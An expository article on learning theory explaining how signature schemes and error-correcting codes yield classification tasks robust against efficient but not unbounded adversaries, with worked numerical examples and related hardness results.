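# Digital-signature constructions that separate efficient from unbounded attackers in robust classification

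## What does it mean to be robust only against efficient attackers?

Digital-signature constructions in robust classification are artificial learning tasks in which every input carries a digital signature, a string of bits that in practice only the holder of a secret key can produce. An attacker who changes an input needs a new signature to match. With unlimited computing power, the attacker can find one by trying every possible string, but this is infeasible with realistic computing power. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2020) devised these tasks in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* to settle an open question in learning theory, which was whether a classifier can ever be robust because attacks are hard to compute. The approach comes from cryptography, which has long relied on computational hardness.

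### Classifiers, budgets and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function h that takes an input x, here a string of bits, and returns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an e-mail. A learning algorithm, or learner, builds h from labelled examples (x, y) drawn from a distribution D. The risk of h is the probability that it mislabels a new example from D, Pr[h(x) ≠ y]. Risk therefore measures performance on natural inputs, the ones that D produces when nobody interferes.

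An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. For bit strings, the size of the change is usually measured by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 are at distance two. The attacker's budget b is the largest distance allowed between the original input and the altered one, and adversarial risk is the probability that the classifier errs when an attacker may change the input within that budget.

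Suppose that D yields only two strings, 00000 with label 0 and 11111 with label 1, each half the time. A classifier that reads only the first bit has risk zero, but changing that bit fools it. For example, it gives 10000 the label 1 even though the original string was 00000. Its adversarial risk at budget one is therefore 1. A classifier that takes the majority of the five bits also has risk zero, but it withstands any two changes and fails only at three. Ordinary accuracy is the same for both classifiers. A figure for adversarial risk also means little on its own. It depends on the data distribution, the measure of distance and the size of the permitted change, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, points out.

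### Attacks that exist and attacks that someone can find

At budget two, the majority classifier is robust in the strongest sense, because no adversarial example exists. Each of its two natural inputs has 16 strings within two changes, counting itself, and the classifier labels all of them correctly. Most theoretical work on robustness aims for this kind of guarantee, but it is impossible for some tasks. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a limit for every classification task whose inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits. If a classifier has a risk of 1 per cent, changing about 1.17√n bits is enough to raise it to 50 per cent. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 changes.

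A theorem like this one establishes that the damaging changes exist, but as Diochnos and colleagues note, finding them may still be computationally infeasible. A string of 1,000 bits has more than 10²³ neighbours within ten changes, and trying them one by one would take a very long time. But a large search space is weak protection by itself. If we stretch the toy example to 1,000 bits, the same obvious flip still fools the first-bit classifier. A defender needs a reason to believe that every efficient search method will fail, including methods that nobody has thought of yet.

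Encryption with a short key is a familiar example of security that holds only against efficient attackers. Suppose a million-bit message is encrypted with a 128-bit key. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can decrypt the intercepted text under each of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys. This leaves at most 2¹²⁸ candidate messages out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and if the original was ordinary English, very probably only one candidate will read as English. No cipher design can prevent this attack, because there are far fewer keys than possible messages. The encryption protects only against people who cannot carry out 2¹²⁸ trials, which is enough for most purposes. Garg and colleagues took this as their model and asked whether classifiers could likewise be robust against efficient attackers but not unbounded ones.

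Here, an efficient attacker is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the input length n, for example as n² or n⁵⁰ but not as 2ⁿ. For our purposes, we can equivalently treat the attacker as a circuit, a network of logic gates, with polynomially many gates. An unbounded attacker has no limit on computation and finds any adversarial example that exists within the perturbation budget.

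### Signatures, one-way functions and codes

A signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms. Key generation randomly produces a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk. Signing takes sk and a message and returns a signature. Verification takes vk, the message and the signature, and returns yes or no. Signatures from the signing algorithm always pass verification.

The security property is unforgeability. In the version that Garg and colleagues use, the attacker sees vk, chooses a message, receives a valid signature on it, and then tries to forge a valid signature on a different message. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker succeeds with only negligible probability, meaning a probability that eventually drops below one over any polynomial in the key length n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not. A second valid signature on the same message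 does not count as a forgery. This is harmless for classification because the message, and therefore its correct label, has not changed.

No signature scheme resists an unbounded attacker. Verification is public, and every message has at least one valid signature, the one the honest signer would produce. An attacker can therefore find a valid signature by running the verification algorithm on every string of the right length. With 100-bit signatures, this takes up to 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Like short-key encryption, signatures are secure only against attackers with limited computation, which makes them a promising basis for a task that separates efficient attackers from unbounded ones.

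Digital signatures depend on one-way functions. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. This means that any efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x has at most a negligible probability of finding an input that f maps to the same value. Multiplying two large primes is the textbook candidate, since recovering the primes from the product appears to be far harder than multiplying them. The existence of one-way functions is an assumption, and about the weakest that cryptography can make, because so many of its tools would imply it. Garg and colleagues rely on John Rompel's 1990 theorem that one-way functions are necessary and sufficient for secure signatures.

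The last tool, an error-correcting code, involves no secret. It turns a string into a longer one from which anyone can recover the original, even after a limited number of changes. The code rate is the length of the original divided by the length of the encoding, and the error rate is the fraction of changed bits that decoding tolerates, wherever those bits are. For instance, a code with rate 1/4 and error rate 1/20 turns a 250-bit key into a 1,000-bit string, and decoding recovers the key after any 50 changes. Roughly, each input travels with a signature and the encoded verification key, written [vk], so an efficient attacker can neither sign an altered input nor, within the budget, swap the key for one of their own.

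### The security game

Cryptographers usually define security with a game between a challenger and an attacker, and then bound the attacker's chance of winning. Garg and colleagues define robustness in the same way. Their game has a classification task, a learner and a budget b, and it runs as follows.

1. The challenger draws a set of labelled examples from D and runs the learner on them to obtain a classifier h.
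2. The challenger draws one more example (x, y) from D and hands it to the attacker, correct label included.
3. The attacker may query h on any inputs and may draw further examples from D. The attacker then outputs a string x′.

The attacker has black-box access to h, meaning that it sees the classifier's answers but not its inner workings. The set-up doesn't depend on this, and Garg and colleagues mention variants that strengthen the attacker by letting it inspect the classifier or by giving it access to the true labelling function. The budget is a real restriction, however, because it confines the attacker to the neighbourhood of one natural input. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study a different model, in which the attacker may submit any inputs and the defender may flag suspicious ones.

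The winning conditions involve one more piece of notation. Besides the ordinary labels, h may output a rejection symbol, ⋆, by which it declares an input tampered with instead of labelling it. If the attacker returns the input unchanged, so that x′ = x, the attacker wins when h(x) ≠ y. If x′ differs from x, the attacker wins only when all of the following hold:

- x′ lies within Hamming distance b of x;
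- h(x′) ≠ y;
- h(x′) ≠ ⋆.

Whether the rejection symbol ⋆ counts as an error depends on whether the attacker has changed the input. If h outputs ⋆ on a changed input, it has detected the tampering and the attack has failed. Rejecting a legitimate, unchanged input x is an error, because ⋆ is never the correct label and so h(x) ≠ y.

The rules treat changed and unchanged inputs differently so that adversarial risk can never fall below ordinary risk. An attacker who returns x unchanged wins with probability exactly equal to the ordinary risk. If the three conditions for changed inputs also applied to unchanged ones, no attacker could win against a classifier that rejects everything. Its adversarial risk would be zero and it would look perfectly robust, even though its ordinary risk is 1 because it never gives a correct label. Under the actual rules, an attacker beats this classifier every time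 by returning x unchanged.

The rules favor the classifier by not counting an attack as successful if it only makes the classifier refuse to answer. This suits a mail filter better than a car that has to read a traffic sign.

If the learner is efficient and D can be sampled efficiently, the challenger in this game runs in polynomial time. So anyone who claims to have broken the classifier can prove it by playing the game and winning noticeably more often than the guarantee permits. Cryptographers call such a security claim falsifiable.

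### Which label counts as the right one

For a changed input x′, the game compares h(x′) with y, the label of the original input x. Under this corrupted-input rule, the classifier must recover the correct answer for x from a corrupted copy alone. The main alternative, the error-region rule, compares h(x′) with the true label of x′ itself. If c is the true labelling function, the attacker wins under the corrupted-input rule when h(x′) ≠ c(x), and under the error-region rule when h(x′) ≠ c(x′). *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls these rules "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball" respectively, and *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) describes the corrupted-input rule as the more widely used.

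The corrupted-input and error-region rules give different results in the five-bit example. With a budget of three, an attacker can change 00000 to 11100, which the majority classifier labels 1. The attacker wins under the corrupted-input rule because the original label was 0. But if every string's true label is its majority bit, 1 is the correct label for 11100, so the attacker loses under the error-region rule.

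The conflict is sharpest for parity, where the true label depends on whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, so flipping any single bit changes it. Gourdeau and colleagues observe that under the corrupted-input rule, even the true labelling function then has adversarial risk 1 at a budget of one bit. They prefer the error-region rule because under it the true labelling function has adversarial risk 0 on every task, since it cannot disagree with itself.

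The corrupted-input rule can also be the more lenient of the two. Diochnos and colleagues worked out both for monotone conjunctions, rules that give the label 1 exactly when every bit in a chosen set is 1. Suppose that the true rule uses five bits and the learned one uses 100, with inputs uniformly random. If the attacker can change six bits, their formulas give an error-region risk of 1 and a corrupted-input risk of only about 3 per cent. Six changes are always enough to reach a string on which the two rules disagree, because the attacker can set the five bits of the true rule to 1 and make sure that some other bit of the learned rule is 0. Under the corrupted-input rule, the attacker usually has to make the learned rule answer 1 on an input whose true label is 0. This requires setting all 100 of its bits to 1, which takes around 50 changes on a typical input. The risk of about 3 per cent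 is the learned rule's ordinary error, on inputs where the true label is 1 and it answers 0.

The two rules coincide when no change within the budget alters the true label. Garg and colleagues regard images and speech as natural cases, since a picture of a cat with a few altered pixels is still a picture of a cat. They use the corrupted-input rule, which is convenient for signed inputs. Most strings that an attacker could submit carry an invalid signature and never occur naturally, so it is unclear what their true labels would be. The corrupted-input rule doesn't need those labels because it scores against the original label y. The error-region rule would need them. It would also make it reasonable to give the attacker access to the true labelling function, since the attacker would have to find an input on which the classifier disagrees with that function.

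### Adversarial risk for the two kinds of attacker

The adversarial risk of a classifier h against a class of attackers is the highest probability of winning the game that any attacker in the class achieves (strictly, the supremum of those probabilities). Garg and colleagues write AdvRisk_b(h) when the only restriction is the budget b, and AdvRisk_{b,s}(h) when the attacker must also be a circuit with at most s gates. The same notation applies to a learner, but the probability then includes the randomness of training.

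For an unbounded attacker the game collapses into a statement about existence. Such an attacker can query h on every string within the budget and pick out a winning one if there is any, so it follows from the rules that AdvRisk_b(h) is the probability that either h errs on x itself or some x′ within distance b receives a label other than y and ⋆. This is the older, purely information-theoretic notion of robustness. Limiting the circuit size can only help the defender, and doing nothing is always open to the attacker, so the three quantities stand in a fixed order:

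Risk(h) ≤ AdvRisk_{b,s}(h) ≤ AdvRisk_b(h).

Robustness against efficient attackers concerns the middle term. Because "polynomial" describes growth, the definition applies to a whole family of tasks and classifiers, one for each input length n. The family is computationally robust with risk at most R(n) if, for every polynomial s(n), there is a negligible function negl(n) such that

AdvRisk_{b,s}(hₙ) ≤ R(n) + negl(n).

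The 2019 preprint by Garg and colleagues omits the plus sign in this formula, but the published version includes it. Without the sign, the formula would give an implausibly strong guarantee instead of a modest one.

The definition includes a negligible term because an efficient attacker can always succeed by luck, and because efficient and unbounded attackers barely differ at short lengths. At n = 20, an attacker who takes n⁵ steps takes 3.2 million, more than the roughly one million 20-bit strings. At n = 100, the same attacker takes ten billion steps, but there are about 10³⁰ strings. The definition only requires the attacker's advantage to shrink toward zero as n grows, and doesn't give a figure for any particular key size. A designer who needs one can fix the circuit size s and require a plain bound at that size, which Garg and colleagues consider equally valid.

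A separation is a task and a budget for which the risk under efficient attackers stays close to the ordinary risk, while the risk under unbounded attackers is much larger. This requires adversarial examples that are abundant but that no efficient search finds. Neither toy classifier gives a separation on strings of n zeros or n ones. Both kinds of attacker always defeat the first-bit classifier, because its adversarial examples are trivial to find. Neither kind can defeat the majority classifier at budgets below n/2, because no adversarial examples exist within that budget.

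Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn, in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2019), and Degwekar and colleagues, in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, also connect computational hardness to robustness. They study tasks for which a robust classifier exists but is hard for any efficient learner to find. The computational limit hurts the defender in these tasks, whereas in the game of Garg and colleagues it restricts the attacker and so helps the defender.

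## How does a signed input stop an efficient attacker but not an unbounded one?

Garg and colleagues put the computational burden on the attacker by turning a base problem Q into a signed problem P. Q can be any classification task with an accurate but fragile classifier. The classifier stays unchanged, and a signature check in front of it rejects altered inputs.

### The construction

The 2019 preprint numbers this Construction 7 and its guarantee Theorem 8. In the published version they are Construction 5 and Theorem 6. The ingredients are:

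- a base problem Q, whose inputs are strings of d bits drawn with their labels from a distribution D, and a classifier h for it with risk α;
- a signature scheme with signatures of ℓ bits;
- an error-correcting code with error rate er, which turns the verification key vk into an n-bit string [vk] that still decodes to vk after any er·n changes.

Garg and colleagues keep Q fixed and let n grow, so n now stands for the length of the encoded key. A longer key also makes the signatures harder to forge. The sampler produces one example of the signed problem as follows.

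1. Draw a labelled example (x, y) from D.
2. Generate a fresh key pair (sk, vk).
3. Sign x with sk to obtain a signature σ.
4. Encode vk as [vk], and output the input (x, σ, [vk]) with the label y.

The signing key sk is not part of the output, and nobody needs it again. The signed input has d + ℓ + n bits and keeps the label of x. The classifier for the signed problem, hₙ, takes a string (x, σ, c), where c should be an encoded key. It decodes c, checks the signature and only then consults h:

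hₙ(x, σ, c) = h(x) if Verify(Decode(c), x, σ) returns yes, and ⋆ otherwise.

This classifier contains no secrets. It consists of h and two public algorithms, so anyone who can train a classifier for Q can build one for P. They strip the signature and key from each training example, train h on what remains, and run the check before h.

Signatures normally tie a message to a known signer, but here every example has a fresh key pair and no known signer. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign any picture and produce an input that passes the check, so the signature ties x to one particular key but is no evidence of where x came from. The attacker can't swap in their own key, because the budget keeps them close to an input that already contains somebody else's. Garg and colleagues chose fresh keys over a single permanent pair mainly so that the learner needs only examples and anyone can sample the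 distribution.

### The attacker's options

The attacker receives (x, σ, [vk]) and the label y, and may change up to er·n bits anywhere in the string. The attacker can try four strategies.

- Replace σ with another valid signature on the same x. The classifier still outputs h(x), so the attacker wins only if h was wrong about x to begin with.
- Change x to some x′ that h mislabels, and leave σ alone. The old signature doesn't fit the new message, so hₙ outputs ⋆ and the attack fails. If σ did happen to fit x′ as well, the pair (x′, σ) would be a forgery.
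- Change x to x′ and look for a new signature σ′ on x′ that is valid under vk. This is forgery in the plain sense. No efficient attacker manages it with more than negligible probability.
- Generate a new key pair (sk′, vk′), sign x′ with sk′, and write the new key over the old one. Every step of this is easy to compute. The code blocks it, because after er·n changes or fewer the key part still decodes to vk, and the new signature is not valid under vk.

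More computing power doesn't help an attacker swap the key, because the decoder returns vk for every string within er·n changes of [vk]. It does help with forging, since an attacker with enough time can always find a valid signature. The separation between efficient and unbounded attackers therefore comes entirely from forging.

### Why an efficient attacker gains nothing

The first half of Theorem 8 states that hₙ is computationally robust with risk at most α at budget er·n:

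AdvRisk_{er·n,s}(hₙ) ≤ α + negl(n).

Changing up to er·n bits therefore gains an attacker of polynomial size s(n) only a negligible amount over changing nothing.

On a natural input, the key decodes correctly and the honest signature passes verification, so hₙ outputs h(x). It never rejects a natural input and errs exactly when h does, so its ordinary risk is α.

Suppose an attacker wins with the string (x′, σ′, c′). The whole string is within er·n changes of the original, so c′ is within er·n changes of [vk] and decodes to vk. The classifier didn't output ⋆, so σ′ is a valid signature on x′ under vk. If x′ = x, the classifier outputs h(x), and since the attacker won, h(x) ≠ y. This is an original error of h, which has probability at most α. If x′ ≠ x, the attacker has a valid signature on a message that the signer never signed under this key, which is a forgery. The probability of winning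 is therefore at most α plus the probability of a forgery.

Garg and colleagues show that an efficient attacker on the classifier rarely forges a signature. They use a reduction, the usual method in cryptography, which turns any attacker on the classifier into an attacker on the signature scheme.

1. It draws (x, y) from D and asks the signer for a signature on x.
2. It receives vk and σ, computes [vk], and gives (x, σ, [vk]) and y to the attacker on the classifier.
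3. It answers that attacker's queries. If the attacker asks how hₙ labels some string, the forger decodes, verifies and runs h. If the attacker asks for more examples, the forger draws them from D and signs them with new keys of its own.
4. When the attacker outputs (x′, σ′, c′), the forger outputs (x′, σ′).

The attacker sees exactly what it would see in the real game, so it wins just as often. Whenever it wins with x′ ≠ x, the forger has broken the signature scheme. If an efficient attacker could raise the error rate of hₙ from 10 to 11 per cent, this procedure would forge signatures at least 1 per cent of the time, which is impossible if the scheme is secure.

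The forger must itself be efficient, which requires polynomial-size circuits for sampling D and computing h. Garg and colleagues note that without these circuits, the signature scheme would have to remain secure against attackers with oracle access to both operations. The forger also needs a fast decoder for step 3, which affects the choice of code.

The forger requests only one signature under vk, so the proof requires only that the signature scheme be secure when each key is used once, a property called one-time unforgeability. The attacker may see many other signed examples, but each has its own independent key pair, and the attacker could have produced such examples without help. Even one-time unforgeability is slightly stronger than necessary, because Garg and colleagues let the forger see vk before it chooses a message, and this forger doesn't need to.

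The argument does not require adversarial examples for h to be hard to find. The bound would hold even if the attacker had a table listing, for every x, the nearest x′ that h mislabels, because the table contains no information about the keys. The only computational difficulty is in signing x′.

### Why an unbounded attacker succeeds

The second half of the theorem compares hₙ with the original classifier. For every budget b,

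AdvRisk_{b+ℓ}(hₙ) ≥ AdvRisk_b(h).

The proof describes an attack on any input (x, σ, [vk]) for which some x′ within b changes of x satisfies h(x′) ≠ y. The unbounded attacker finds x′, and then a valid signature σ′ on it, by exhaustive search, and outputs (x′, σ′, [vk]). The key part is unchanged, so it decodes to vk. The signature is valid, so hₙ outputs h(x′), which is wrong. The attack changes at most b bits of x and at most ℓ bits of the signature. If h already errs on x, the attacker returns the input unchanged.

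A short argument that Garg and colleagues don't spell out gives a bound from the other side. At any budget k up to er·n, a winning string must contain some x′ within k changes of x that h mislabels, since the classifier's answer is h(x′). That x′ would have fooled h without any signature. So, as long as b + ℓ ≤ er·n,

AdvRisk_b(h) ≤ AdvRisk_{b+ℓ}(hₙ) ≤ AdvRisk_{b+ℓ}(h).

Against an unbounded attacker, then, the signature never makes the classifier weaker, and it protects it by at most ℓ bits.

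The two halves of the theorem give a separation when a single budget satisfies both, so that b + ℓ ≤ er·n, and when h's risk under attack at budget b is much higher than its ordinary risk α. The first condition is easy to meet for large n. The base problem is fixed, so b is constant, and Garg and colleagues use signatures of polylogarithmic length, meaning at most some fixed power of log n. Signatures this short require a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. The unbounded attacker therefore needs only polylogarithmically many changes, while the efficient attacker fails even with a number of changes proportional to n.

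Because d stays fixed while n grows, er·n eventually exceeds d. Once it does, the efficient attacker is allowed to replace the entire picture of a cat with one of a dog, but it still fails because it cannot sign the dog picture under the cat's key. The theorem's limit on attacks against h comes from controlling which inputs reach h, regardless of whether x and x′ look alike.

The theorem also covers only one classifier, hₙ, so it does not show whether another classifier for the same signed problem could resist the unbounded attacker.

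Earlier work in communication theory combined signatures with error-correcting codes. The "attacker" there is a noisy channel that changes bits in transit. Micali, Peikert and colleagues, in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise*, sign each message and encode the message and signature together. If the channel is efficient, the receiver can recover binary messages after nearly half the bits have changed, whereas an unbounded channel can defeat any such scheme at error rates above one quarter. Construction 7 encodes only the key. If it encoded x too, the decoder would undo every change to x within the code's limit, so even an unbounded attacker could not use those changes to cause an error.

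### A worked example

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels of 24 bits each, so x has 24,576 bits. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that changing a single pixel, and so at most 24 bits, was enough to fool the networks it tested on 68 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images. The search method needed little information about the network's inner workings, so these adversarial examples were not hard to find. Let h be a network of this kind, and suppose it mislabels 10 per cent of unaltered pictures. Then α is 0.10, and its adversarial risk at b = 24 is at least 0.68.

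Ed25519, specified in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017), can serve as the example signature scheme. It uses 256-bit verification keys and 512-bit signatures. It aims at roughly 128-bit security, meaning that the best known attacks should take on the order of 2¹²⁸ operations. Josefsson and Liusvaara note that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break it, so the efficient attacker in this example is one without such a machine. Ed25519 keys can safely sign many messages, which is more than the construction needs.

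If the encoded key has 8,192 bits, a signed picture has 24,576 + 512 + 8,192 = 33,280 bits, about a third more than the picture alone.

The encoding can survive more changes when the encodings of different keys are farther apart. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound from coding theory guarantees that there are binary codes of rate at least 1 − H(δ) in which any two encodings differ in at least a fraction δ of their bits, where H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) is the binary entropy function. The rate in this example is 256/8,192, or 1/32. Solving 1 − H(δ) = 1/32 gives δ ≈ 0.396, so there is a code in which the encodings of any two keys differ in at least 3,243 places. After 1,621 changes, a string is still closer to the original encoding than to any other, because twice 1,621 is less than 3,243.

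The unbounded attacker fools hₙ on at least 68 per cent of pictures by changing at most 536 bits, with at most 24 in the picture and 512 in the signature. The efficient attacker may change up to 1,621 bits, and the error rate still stays at 10 per cent, apart from the tiny chance of a forgery. Every budget from 536 to 1,621 bits therefore separates the two attackers.

The figure of 536 is an upper bound because it allows for changing every bit of the signature. Two unrelated 512-bit strings differ in about half their bits, so a typical forged signature takes about 256 changes and the whole attack about 280. An attacker with unlimited time can make fewer changes by choosing the forgery closest to σ. An Ed25519 signature consists of a point R on a curve and a number S. There are at least about 2²⁵² choices of R, and for each of them some S makes the signature valid. If these signatures are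 distributed like random strings among the 2⁵¹² possibilities, the nearest one is, by a rough count, about 60 changes from σ, and the whole attack would take about 84.

The construction has to encode the key. If each input carried the bare 256-bit key instead, an efficient attacker could change one pixel, generate a new key pair, sign the altered picture and overwrite both the signature and the key. With the same numbers, this would typically take 24 + 256 + 128 = 408 changes, well within the budget of 536, and would require no forgery.

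With the encoding in place, the key swap still works but takes many more changes. The encodings of two random keys differ in about 4,096 of the 8,192 places. If the decoder corrects 1,621 changes, the attacker only has to bring the string within 1,621 places of the new encoding, which takes about 2,475 changes. The signature and the pixel bring the total to roughly 2,750. With a larger budget, an efficient attacker can swap the key and use the one-pixel search to fool the classifier about as often as that search fooled the original network, so the separation in this example disappears. Theorem 8 gives no guarantee for budgets between 1,621 and roughly 2,750 changes.

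### Codes with a fast decoder

The Gilbert–Varshamov bound proves that a suitable code exists but doesn't provide a fast way to decode it. Comparing a damaged string with the encodings of all 2²⁵⁶ keys is infeasible, so a classifier that had to decode a key this way for every input would be unusable. The lack of a fast decoder also affects the proof, because the forger has to decode keys to answer the attacker's queries to hₙ. Without a fast decoder, the figure of 1,621 holds for attackers who make no such queries. For attackers who do, it also requires assuming that Ed25519 remains unforgeable when the attacker can use a decoder whose running time isn't counted.

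Fast decoding is possible if the encoding corrects fewer changes or is longer. The simplest method is to write each bit of the key 1,101 times and decode by majority vote. An attacker needs 551 changes to flip one bit of the key, so the encoding survives any 550 changes. This is just enough to exceed 536, but the encoded key takes up 281,856 bits, more than eleven times the length of the picture.

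Binary Goppa codes, a family from around 1970, do much better. Bernstein's *Understanding binary-Goppa decoding* describes a polynomial-time decoder that corrects t changes in an encoding of n bits. If the code uses a field with 2^m elements, where n is at most 2^m, the encoding can hold a message of at least n − mt bits. With n = 8,192, m = 13 and t = 610, that is at least 262 bits, enough for an Ed25519 key. So an encoding of the original length, with a practical decoder, can survive more than 536 changes. Extra length is needed only to reach 1,621 changes, which by the same formula with m = 15 takes an encoding of 24,571 bits, about as long as the picture itself.

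| Encoding of the 256-bit key | Length in bits | Changes corrected | Fast decoder | Budgets with a separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert–Varshamov code | 8,192 | 1,621 | not guaranteed | 536 to 1,621 |
| Goppa code, m = 13 | 8,192 | 610 | yes | 536 to 610 |
| Goppa code, m = 15 | 24,571 | 1,621 | yes | 536 to 1,621 |
| 1,101-fold repetition | 281,856 | 550 | yes | 536 to 550 |

No choice of code could raise the number of tolerated changes much beyond 1,621 at a length of 8,192 bits. Micali and colleagues recall the classical result that, unless encodings are exponentially longer than messages, a binary code whose decoder must return a single answer can only correct error rates below one quarter. For 8,192 bits, this means fewer than 2,048 changes.

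Garg and colleagues' asymptotic theorem requires a code whose rate and error rate both stay above some positive constant as the key grows. *Tracing AG Codes* (2025) credits the first explicit binary construction of such codes to Justesen in 1972 and mentions later codes, based on expander graphs, with very efficient decoding. Newer work comes closer to the Gilbert–Varshamov bound. In *Concatenated Codes with One Inner Code*, Maeda and Kondo (2026) construct random binary codes of low rate whose distance guarantee matches the leading term of the bound. Encoding and decoding take polynomial time, but decoding is only guaranteed to work within a certain radius.

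Constant rates make the efficient attacker's budget proportional to n, but a separation doesn't require a budget that large. For example, suppose a key has k bits and the encoding repeats each bit k times. Then n = k², and majority voting corrects about k/2 changes, or √n/2. This is a vanishing fraction of the encoding, but it still grows faster than the polylogarithmic number of changes that the unbounded attacker needs.

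## Does the unbounded attacker defeat every classifier or only some?

Theorem 8 shows only that the unbounded attacker defeats hₙ, which is built on a fragile h. Whether other classifiers for the same signed problem do better depends on the base problem, the budget and the scoring rule. For some signed problems, the unbounded attacker defeats every accurate classifier, even if the defender also has unlimited computing power.

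### A task with a better classifier

Suppose the base problem is the toy task of all-zero and all-one strings, lengthened to 1,000 bits, and h reads only the first bit. With the same signatures and encoded key as in the photograph example, Theorem 8 gives a separation at every budget from 513 to 1,621. The unbounded attacker needs one change to the string and at most 512 to the signature.

But the defender could ignore the signature and the key and use a classifier that looks at all 1,000 bits, answering 0 on the all-zero string, 1 on the all-one string, and ⋆ on everything else. An attacker must change all 1,000 bits to get a wrong label from this classifier, so it withstands every attacker, efficient or not, at budgets up to 999. Between 513 and 999 changes, the unbounded attacker therefore beats hₙ only because h was a poor choice.

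The same reasoning applies to any base problem. If some classifier for Q withstands k changes, a defender can apply it to x, ignore the rest of the signed input, and withstand k changes there too. For this defence to escape the attack in Theorem 8, k must be at least b + ℓ. Withstanding b changes is not enough, because the attacker can also use on x the ℓ changes allotted to the signature. In the CIFAR-10 example, b + ℓ is 536 bits, or about 2 per cent of the picture. A person would probably still recognise most pictures with that many bits changed. Garg and colleagues also write that their theorem doesn't rule out robust classifiers for the same problem, and they give human vision as a reason to expect them for images.

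Gluch and colleagues summarise the result more strongly, saying that the signed classifiers resist polynomial-time attackers "although no classifier is robust against unbounded ones". The quoted claim is false for the 1,000-bit task with a budget of 600. It can be true for other base problems and larger budgets, but that requires a separate argument.

### Tasks on which every efficient learner fails

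A robust classifier is of little use to a defender who can't find it, so Garg and colleagues look for base problems on which no polynomial-time learner finds a classifier with useful robustness. They call these problems robust-hard. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, by Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, gives a clear example.

The example uses a pseudorandom function, a function F_k chosen by a secret key k. Anyone who knows k can compute F_k quickly, but without k no efficient algorithm can tell its values from coin tosses. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do. Here F_k takes a string and returns one bit, and the task produces its examples as follows.

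1. Toss a fair coin to choose the label y.
2. Draw a random string u and compute the bit F_k(u) ⊕ y, which equals F_k(u) if y is 0 and is the opposite bit if y is 1.
3. Encode u and this bit together with an error-correcting code, giving m bits from which the original is recoverable after any m/8 changes.
4. Put y in front as a tag, and output (y, Encode(u, F_k(u) ⊕ y)) with the label y.

Learning to classify natural inputs is trivial because the first bit is the label. But a classifier that reads only the first bit fails if an attacker flips it. Someone who knows k can instead ignore the tag, decode the rest, compute F_k(u), and answer 0 if it matches the decoded bit and 1 if it doesn't. This classifier withstands any attacker who changes at most m/8 bits.

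The learner doesn't know k. Its training examples reveal F_k(u) for the strings u that occur in them, but for a new u the value still looks like a random bit. The learner therefore needs the tag to predict the label, and the attacker in the proof makes it useless by setting every tag to 0. Degwekar and colleagues show that a classifier from any efficient learner then gives the right label with probability at most 1/2 + negl(n).

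This probability is an average over random keys. For any fixed key, a learner with that key built in succeeds. The hardness is therefore a property of the whole family of tasks, when the learner doesn't know which one it faces.

The trick of adding a coordinate that reveals the label goes back to *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*. Its original preprint proved hardness only for statistical-query algorithms, which learn from averages over the data and never use individual examples. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced this restriction with a standard cryptographic assumption. In its task, one class consists of random strings. The other consists of strings that a generator expands from a short random seed, and these look random to anyone without a secret factorisation. Degwekar and colleagues observe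 that the efficient robust classifier for this task is only known to tolerate a constant number of changed bits. Robust-hardness doesn't depend on how many changes that classifier tolerates, because it concerns only what efficient learners fail to find.

### The correct bound for two labels

The formal definition of a robust-hard problem requires that every polynomial-time learner L satisfy

AdvRisk_b(L) ≥ 1 − negl(n).

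This bound appears in both the preprint and the published version by Garg and colleagues, but no task with two equally likely labels can meet it. A learner may ignore its data and return the classifier that always answers 0. This classifier is wrong on half of all inputs, and no attack can change its answer, so its adversarial risk is exactly 1/2 at every budget.

Degwekar and colleagues prove a bound equivalent to an adversarial risk of at least 1/2 − negl(n). Bubeck and colleagues likewise state that an efficient learner's robust accuracy is close to chance, or about one half for two balanced labels.

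These papers consider classifiers that always answer, whereas the game of Garg and colleagues also allows ⋆. A classifier that rejected the attacker's inputs would not lose the game, so the hardness might disappear. For the tagged task it doesn't, as a slightly different attack shows. Let the attacker flip the tag and leave everything else alone. The input becomes

(1 − y, Encode(u, F_k(u) ⊕ y)).

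A natural input with the label 1 − y would have the opposite bit after u. But for a new u that bit looks uniformly random in both cases, so an efficiently learned classifier can't distinguish the altered input from a natural one. Let δ be the classifier's error on natural inputs, with rejections counted as errors. The classifier returns the label in the tag with probability 1 − δ on natural inputs, so it must do the same on altered inputs, up to a negligible difference. The tag on an altered input gives the wrong label, so the attacker wins with probability at least 1 − δ − negl(n).

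Rejecting more inputs doesn't help, because a classifier that rejects altered inputs must reject natural ones equally often. The attacker can also return the input unchanged and win with probability δ. The larger of δ and 1 − δ is at least 1/2, so the adversarial risk of every efficient learner is at least 1/2 − negl(n), with or without rejection.

This calculation also shows that the printed bound is correct for any learner whose error on natural inputs is negligible: its adversarial risk is at least 1 − negl(n). If the error is 1 per cent, the risk is at least 99 per cent, minus a negligible amount.

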